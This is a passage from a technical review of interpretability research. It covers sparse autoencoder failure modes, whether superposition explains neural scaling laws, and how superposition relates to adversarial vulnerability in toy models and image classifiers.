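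Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by training nested groups of latents. The first group reconstructs the activation alone, the first and second reconstruct it together, and so on. If a general latent in the first group failed to fire where a specialized latent in a later group does, the first group's reconstruction would be worse. In Gemma-2-2B, this training lowered the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same sparsity, while explained variance fell by two percentage points. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs beyond reducing absorption is less certain. They had the most accurate latents in tests by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, but Korznikov and colleagues, using their own training settings and a different measure of recovery, found them the worst of four designs on the same benchmark.

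### Correlation and hedging

Correlated features cause a different error when an SAE has too few latents. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions, equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, and the SAE has only one latent for both. If the latent represents one feature, it explains half of the total variance. If it points halfway between the two, it explains (1 + 0.5)/2, or 75%. The reconstruction loss therefore pushes the latent towards a mixture of both features, an effect known as hedging.

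An SAE that allows too few active latents also mixes correlated features, and one that allows too many mixes features in other ways. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that many commonly used SAEs allow too few. In *SynthSAEBench*, stronger correlations raised the explained variance but slightly lowered the F1 score, so reconstruction was again misleading.

However, some mixed latents may be correct. The bag-of-words autoencoder itself gives correlated words overlapping directions and sometimes barely distinguishes them. As Shi and colleagues point out, an SAE that merges such features may describe the network accurately, even though its latents don't match the list of features in the data.

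### Many latents on one curve

Wider SAEs often replace one latent with several narrower ones, which researchers call splitting. Splitting may reveal finer features, but it can also occur when there are none. Shi and colleagues describe an example with data from two Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalties, a random dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower loss than the best possible dictionary of two, because the additional latents can fit the continuous variation within each cloud.

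Curves create a similar incentive. Suppose a feature lies on a circle of radius 1. Four latents, one for each direction along two axes, can reconstruct every point exactly, and their total activation averages 4/π ≈ 1.27. With eight evenly spaced latents, each point needs the two nearest latents, and the average falls to 1.05. With 24, it falls to 1.006. An L1 penalty therefore favours covering the circle with more latents, each active on a shorter arc, although the gains soon become tiny.

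Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found that trained SAEs do tile a circle in this way. The loss kept falling until the SAE had dozens of latents on the circle. For some higher-dimensional spheres, it kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents.

The danger is that a wide SAE might keep tiling common curves instead of finding rare features. Michaud and colleagues model training as a choice of how to divide N latents among features. They rank features by frequency and assume that the i-th one occurs with probability

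pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α).

If feature i gets nᵢ latents, it adds pᵢL(nᵢ) to the loss. A binary feature needs one latent and gains nothing from a second, so the best SAE represents the N most common features. For a curve, the model assumes L(n) = n^−β, which means that every additional latent helps a little. In the best division, one more latent would lower the loss equally for every feature found. This gives

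nᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α)/(1+β).

If α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If α is larger than β, common features take most of the latents, and the number found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only five times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold (a curve) and all others were binary, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

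### Are real SAEs in this regime?

Michaud and colleagues leave the question open, but one of their experiments is reassuring. When they let the distance from the origin vary between 0.5 and 2, so that the feature varied in strength as well as position, adding latents beyond about two per dimension no longer improved the SAEs.

This is likely because the encoder needs a negative bias to confine a latent to a short arc. For example, a latent might compute ReLU(r cos x − 0.9), where r is the feature's strength and x is its angle from the latent's direction. This latent is active within 26 degrees of that direction when r = 1 and within 63 degrees when r = 2, but it is never active when r = 0.5. A set of latents that tiles the circle well at one strength therefore fits badly at others. In this case, more continuous variation makes the SAE's solution simpler.

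In two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, latent frequency fell with rank as a power law, with exponents of −0.74 and −0.57. The paper suggests from this that α is between 0.5 and 0.7, far above the β of about 0.05 measured for some spheres. But in the paper's model the exponent is −(1 + α), which would make α about −0.26 and −0.43 and put both SAEs in the harmless regime. Latents also need not correspond one to one to features, so neither estimate of α is conclusive.

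Fine tiling should also produce many latents with almost identical directions, but Michaud and colleagues found few of these in Gemma Scope. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97, and in the SAE they examined, these neighbours never became active. This is good evidence against very fine tiling of circles and other simple curves. It can't rule out tiling of higher-dimensional surfaces, because a sphere in eight dimensions has room for more than 100,000 directions whose cosine similarities with each other are all below 0.97.

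Moderate tiling occurs in language models. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, and all of them needed many more latents to reconstruct a curve than the curve's subspace has dimensions. In most of the SAEs, some latents responded to years with a particular last digit and others to years in a particular decade. No single latent shows that the years form a curve.

### Grouping latents

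One repair is to group the latents after training. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which latents tend to be active together, or to exclude each other, after accounting for the other latents. In a small test with three latents each for colours, weekdays and temperatures, the model clearly separated the three groups. A simpler measure of how often latents are active together also worked, but comparing the latents' directions did not. When the researchers applied the statistical model to a whole SAE, it also found an unexpected group that tracks uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. They call grouping latents this way a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

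*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead builds the groups into the SAE by replacing single latents with blocks of several directions and limiting the number of active blocks. A circle then fits in one block with two directions, and dividing it among several blocks no longer makes the code sparser. A further penalty removes directions that a block doesn't need. The paper proves that a sufficiently wide block can represent a whole multidimensional feature, and that every solution with the lowest possible loss on unlimited data recovers the feature's subspace. Ordinary training may not reach such a solution. The subspace also doesn't determine the feature's shape within it, which could be, for example, a continuous ring or seven separate clusters.

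### Large values and unexplained error

Squared error gives the most weight to directions with high variance, whether or not the network uses them. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that had 593 latents clustered around one such direction, although disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output and later activations had only two latents there. Replacing activations with reconstructions also did less than 45% of the usual damage, at the same sparsity, when SAEs were trained on the model's behaviour. But when the output was the only target, separate training runs produced different latents.

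All these SAEs leave some of each activation unexplained. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues quote a fitted formula for the unexplained share of the variance,

0.186 + 2.708 n^−0.317.

This gives an error of 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million. The limit of about 19% is an extrapolation, but it suggests that adding latents alone will not remove the error.

One possible cause is a dense part of the activation, which a sparse code cannot represent efficiently. In a test on purely Gaussian data, doubling the number of latents reduced the error by only about 3%, compared with 16% on GPT-2 activations. In language models, a linear function of the activation could predict the error's squared size with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95, and large SAEs tended to fail on the same passages as small ones, so the error is not simply random noise. In one study of circuits built from SAE latents,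 removing the unexplained part of the residual stream severely disrupted the model's behaviour.

### Dictionaries held near random directions

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so researchers judge SAEs trained on its activations by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether these scores depend on what an SAE has learned by restricting how parts of it could train. They froze the decoder directions at random values in one version and the encoder weights in another. In a third, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

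The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The probing score measures how well a single latent predicts a concept, such as the language of a text. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, while preserving others, such as the language people speak there.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
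|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe each latent and then predict from the description where it would be active. The average score was 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for an SAE whose decoder was kept near its random starting values. So a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own feature directions. However, no constrained version matched the trained SAE on every measure. With a random encoder, for example, only about 30% of latents had a description score above 0.7.

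The version that came closest was also only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 along any feature direction, about 29 times the typical overlap between random directions in this 2,304-dimensional layer. The encoder was free to learn, so a latent could also respond to exactly the right feature. According to the paper, a random starting direction has almost no chance of lying within 0.8 of a given feature, but a latent doesn't have to be that close to carry useful information about it. Tightening the limit to 0.95, which still allows a component of 0.31, lowered the probing score to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68.

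Shi and colleagues raise further objections. On another layer, and in Llama-3-8B, the editing scores were close to 0.5 for all versions, including the trained SAE, so the test could hardly distinguish them. When the probes could use five latents instead of one, the trained SAEs outperformed the best constrained ones by 3% to 8%. A more demanding test on GPT-2 Small required that changing a few latents have the same effect as a specific change to the prompt. An SAE with a random decoder did markedly worse on this test. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the scores, not as a verdict against SAEs.

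Other controls cast doubt on the scores. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that SAEs for untrained transformers often scored about as well on interpretability and reconstruction as SAEs for trained ones. But the difference was very large in the chess test, where the correct answers were available. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared 35 SAEs trained on *SynthSAEBench* with an ideal SAE that had the exact directions and strengths of 4,096 features. On a test of removing spurious correlations, 11 of the 35 ranked above the ideal SAE.

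If SAEs recovered the network's own features, separate training runs should find the same directions. In runs with limited compute, *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that the reconstruction loss could appear to have settled while the similarity between decoders was still within 1.5% of the level for random dictionaries. Agreement was much higher in one comparison of two SAEs with 3,072 latents each, where 94% of the latents in the first had a counterpart in the second with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curves could explain some of the disagreement, because different sets of latents can tile the same curve equally well.

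## Predictions about loss and adversarial examples

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to test the toy model of superposition feature by feature. They have also derived two predictions about whole networks, which they can test without knowing the features. They predict that a language model's loss falls in inverse proportion to its width, and that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. Each outcome has several possible causes, so the best test is to change the amount of superposition in a real network and check whether the outcome changes as predicted.

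### Why loss could fall as 1/m

The loss of language models falls roughly as a power law as the models grow, which is called a neural scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose that superposition explains how the loss depends on the model's width, m. They trained the 2022 autoencoder on up to 10,240 independent features, with one active on average and strengths spread evenly between 0 and 2. Ordinary weight decay left only about m features with their own direction. A reversed version, which pulled every direction toward length 1, made the model represent all the features.

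Suppose that d features have random directions of length 1 in m dimensions and that only one feature is active, with strength v. Every other feature's readout then picks up v times the overlap between its direction and the active one, and the square of that overlap averages 1/m. Over d features, the squared interference totals about v²d/m. If d is larger than m, this exceeds the loss of v² from returning zero everywhere, so the model needs a negative bias to remove most of the interference.

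A typical overlap is about 1/√m, so the bias can shrink with width at the same rate, as −c/√m, where c does not depend on m. The squared interference that still gets past the ReLU then adds up to a total proportional to 1/m. The bias also lowers the active feature's output by c/√m, which adds a squared error of c²/m. Both errors are proportional to 1/m, so doubling the width halves the loss. Liu and colleagues give a shorter version of this argument, in which the loss scales with the squared overlaps. In their largest models, with widths from 8 to 1,024, the fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different distributions of feature frequency.

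The argument depends on what values the features take, because lengthening the feature directions fully corrects for the bias only if the features are binary. For continuous features and a bias of size β, the best length leaves an average squared error of about

β² · Var(v)/E(v²).

This is β²/4 for strengths spread evenly between 0 and 2. If exactly one binary feature were active on every input, the loss could be zero at any width of two or more, as with the polygons of memorized examples. If several binary features are active, the overlaps between them shift each readout by about 1/√m and the 1/m law returns, but only because a ReLU's readout is graded and doesn't round values near 1. A cutoff would remove these errors too. In the earlier example with ten active features, widening the layer from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions would lower the cutoff's rate of false positives from about 3 in 10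 million to less than 1 in a trillion.

### Common and rare features

Without superposition, the loss depends heavily on how often each feature occurs. The best model of width m stores the m most common features and drops the rest, so its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. If the i-th most common feature occurs with probability proportional to i^−a, with a above 1, the loss falls as m^−(a−1). For a = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%.

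With strong superposition, Liu and colleagues found an exponent close to 1 for values of a up to about 1.5. For steeper distributions it rose to about 2(a − 1), so at a = 2 the loss fell as 1/m². They explain this by the limited number of directions that can all have small overlaps. At most m(m + 1)/2 directions can have overlaps of exactly equal size, so roughly the m²/2 most common features get small overlaps and the rarer ones crowd together. The total frequency of the crowded features is proportional to

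(m²)^−(a−1) = m^−2(a−1).

This explanation is incomplete. If the loss is the sum of a 1/m term and a term that falls faster, the 1/m term should dominate in wide models, but the loss of the trained models followed the faster term. Liu and colleagues suggest that training reduces the overlaps of very common features so much that rare features account for most of the remaining loss. They present the rule as an observation and cannot predict exactly where the exponent changes. When they trained models wide enough to give every feature small overlaps, the exponent still rose for steep distributions but stayed below 2(a − 1).

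The exponent of 1 is also only approximate in some toy models. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) reports an exponent of 1.30 ± 0.01 for a related model with a = 1.1, where the rule predicts 1. At that exponent, doubling the width divides the loss by about 2.5 instead of 2.

A power law of frequencies, in which some features occur much more often than others, is different from a heavy-tailed distribution of values, in which a single feature is occasionally much stronger than usual. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, frequencies could be very uneven, but no strength exceeded 2. In the calculation above, any distribution of strengths with a finite variance gives the same exponent and changes only the size of the loss, but their experiments didn't test this.

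### The comparison with language models

To apply the result to language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature. They examined the output heads of models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The output head is a matrix with one row per token, and the dot product of a token's row with the final activation vector gives that token's score. The vocabulary was much larger than the width m, yet every token's row was clearly different from zero, so the heads were in strong superposition. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, with considerable scatter.

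Token frequencies followed a power law with an exponent close to 1 for all four tokenizers and all four text collections. The toy model therefore predicts that loss should fall as 1/m. Liu and colleagues fitted

loss = C/m^α + constant,

with the same C and α for all models, and a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection. The fit had 18 parameters and gave α = 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results for the Chinchilla models, they inferred a similar exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

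These values are close to the prediction, and a theory without superposition would give no obvious reason to expect them when a is near 1. But the output head is a special case, because tokens are discrete and there is a complete list of them. The features in earlier layers are unknown, may vary in strength and may have quite different frequencies, and Liu and colleagues didn't measure overlaps there. The overlaps in the head are also weak evidence, because random rows would also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m.

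Language models also use a different loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, instead of the toy model's squared error. Liu and colleagues argue that this loss, like squared error, depends on squared overlaps when the overlaps are small, because positive and negative first-order terms largely cancel. In their simplified calculation, however, lengthening every row could make the loss arbitrarily small. They attribute the limit on row length to the uncertainty of language, since a sentence often has several reasonable continuations.

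### Other routes to the same exponent

Wider language models are usually deeper too, so a fit to width alone includes some of the effect of depth. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, separate the two with the formula

loss = A/τ^(1/3) + B/m + C/ℓ + L₀,

where τ measures training time and ℓ is the number of layers. They attribute the depth term to layers that do similar work and average out each other's errors. The formula fits the Pythia models well, but the authors acknowledge that the evidence on width and depth is weaker than the evidence on training time. They estimated B, C and L₀ from only six models, with the exponents fixed in advance. The Chinchilla models cover a wider range of shapes and also fit the formula. In an earlier fit with free exponents, Liu and colleagues obtained 0.98 for width and 1.15 for depth.

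Even a width exponent of exactly 1 would not show that superposition is the cause. If many neurons do the same task with independent errors, averaging them also gives a loss proportional to 1/m. The averaging explanation assumes more neurons than the task needs, whereas superposition assumes too few. In another family of theories, which Liu and Gore call the mainstream view, the power laws in the loss come from power laws in the data.

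Researchers could distinguish some of these explanations by training language models of the same depth but different widths on texts with altered word frequencies. The exponent should stay near 1 if superposition determines it, as long as the frequency distribution isn't too steep, but should change with the frequencies if the data determine it. Shi and colleagues similarly call for tests that change width or feature statistics, because measurements on the output head don't identify the mechanism.

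Changing superposition at a fixed width would be a more direct test. In the toy model, more superposition gave a lower loss at the same width. Liu and colleagues compare their reversed weight decay to nGPT, a transformer design that keeps activation vectors and rows of weights at a fixed length and trains faster than usual. But nGPT changes the whole network, so its faster training can't be attributed to superposition alone.

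### How small changes add up

The average loss depends on typical interference, but an attacker can choose the interference by changing many features slightly so that their contributions to one readout all have the same sign.

Suppose the attacker can change the vector of feature values by a total length of ε. The largest possible shift in the readout of feature i is ε times the length of row i of WᵀW. If all directions have length 1, this is

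ε√(1 + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ·wⱼ)²) ≈ ε√(1 + d/m).

With 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the readout shifts by about 10ε. For ε = 0.1, the shift is about 1, enough to make an absent feature look fully present, although a typical feature changes by only 0.0003. A random change of the same length would shift the readout by about 0.003.

The calculation requires continuous values. A binary feature cannot change by 0.0003, and a layer that rounded the features before combining them would remove the whole attack. The calculation also requires that the attacker can change each feature separately, but in an image classifier the attacker controls only the pixels, and each pixel affects many features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that interference could build up over several layers, with each layer's false activations helping to disturb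 the next.

The squared shift divided by ε² is the inverse of the feature's capacity. When all features are equal, this inverse is the number of features per dimension. This fits the original toy result, in which vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues measured vulnerability by calculating the best attack on each feature in their autoencoder and using whichever did the most damage.

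### Attacks in toy models

In that experiment, superposition increased because the features became sparser, and sparser data could affect vulnerability in other ways. Gorton and Lewis repeated it with a stronger attack on models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed antipodal pairs. They then used adversarial training, which mixes attacked inputs with clean ones. The resulting models stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary models at the same sparsity and were harder to attack. They were often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension, so the arrangement of the feature directions probably matters too.

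*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses a task whose correct answer can be checked after every attack. Each class has one or more numbers between 0 and 1 as evidence, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A linear network has to compress all the evidence into m dimensions before choosing a class. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

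When the network's width m equalled the number of classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Narrower networks were vulnerable, but the number of classes alone doesn't explain their vulnerability. Under attacks of the same size, a network of width 5 classified 92% of inputs correctly with five classes and 87% with ten, while a network of width 2 classified only 31% correctly with six. Successful attacks matched the pattern of small changes predicted from the overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

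However, the task makes this result likely. A network with one dimension per class can compute every total exactly, so its answer changes only when the correct class does. A much narrower linear network can't reproduce all the boundaries between classes, and attacks can exploit the difference. The experiment shows that superposition can cause adversarial examples, but not how often it does so in networks with other weaknesses.

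Stevinson and colleagues also suggest why attacks on one network often work on another. When the evidence for different classes was independent, separately trained networks arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When neighbouring classes in a cycle tended to have evidence at the same time, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. So correlations between features, which can make interference helpful on ordinary inputs, can also make attacks more likely to transfer.

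### Adversarial training in image classifiers

Gorton and Lewis looked for the same effects in ResNet18, an image classifier. They could not change superposition directly, so they compared versions with different amounts of adversarial training. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions better, using the same number of active latents. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But adversarial training might make activations vary in fewer dimensions, which would also make them easier to reconstruct.

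They also found that attacked images activated more latents than clean ones. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 to 351 under a strong attack, though a weaker, one-step attack barely changed it. Extra interference would have this effect, but the autoencoder might also activate more latents for any unusual image it had not learned to represent sparsely.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reached a different conclusion about adversarial training. They calculated each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation in a sparse autoencoder, and defined the effective number of features as

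F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

In small networks distinguishing two classes, adversarial training as much as doubled this number. With ten classes, it reduced the number by up to 60%. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the number fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in late ones. The rise in late layers disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide. Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds defensive features if a network has spare capacity and otherwise removes features.

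The two ResNet studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they used different images and different indirect measures. The effective number of features can also change when the features stay the same. Four latents with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% count as 2.6 features, while the same four with equal shares count as 4. A change in the latents' typical strengths can therefore look like a change in superposition. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons and leave experiments that directly change superposition to future work.

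### Widening the last layer of a vision transformer

Stevinson and colleagues changed superposition directly in one part of a realistic network. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and inserted a linear layer of width 2, 3, 5 or 10 just before the output. At width 10, every class can have its own dimension. The adversarial attacks could change each colour value of a pixel by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

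The last column of the table gives the correlation between an attack's actual effect on the classes not directly involved and the effect predicted from the overlaps between class directions.

| Width | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on blurred or noisy images | Correlation with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% | 0.81 |
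| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% | 0.16 |

In narrow layers, the overlaps between classes predict which other classes an attack will affect. Widening the layer reduces the overlaps and weakens this link, but the network remains about as easy to attack. Of the images it classified correctly before the attack, it still classified about 20% correctly afterward at width 2 and 15% at width 10.

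Stevinson and colleagues instead emphasize that accuracy on clean, blurred and noisy images rose with width, while accuracy under attack did not. They argue that vulnerability is therefore not just a result of low capacity. That is a fair conclusion, but if overlap between the classes were the main cause of vulnerability, accuracy under attack should have risen sharply at width 10. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not necessary, and note that an attack will succeed through whichever weakness requires the smallest change.

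Superposition in the transformer's earlier layers could be such a weakness, since the experiment widened only the last layer. Testing this would require reducing the overlaps between features throughout the network while keeping its training data and clean accuracy the same.
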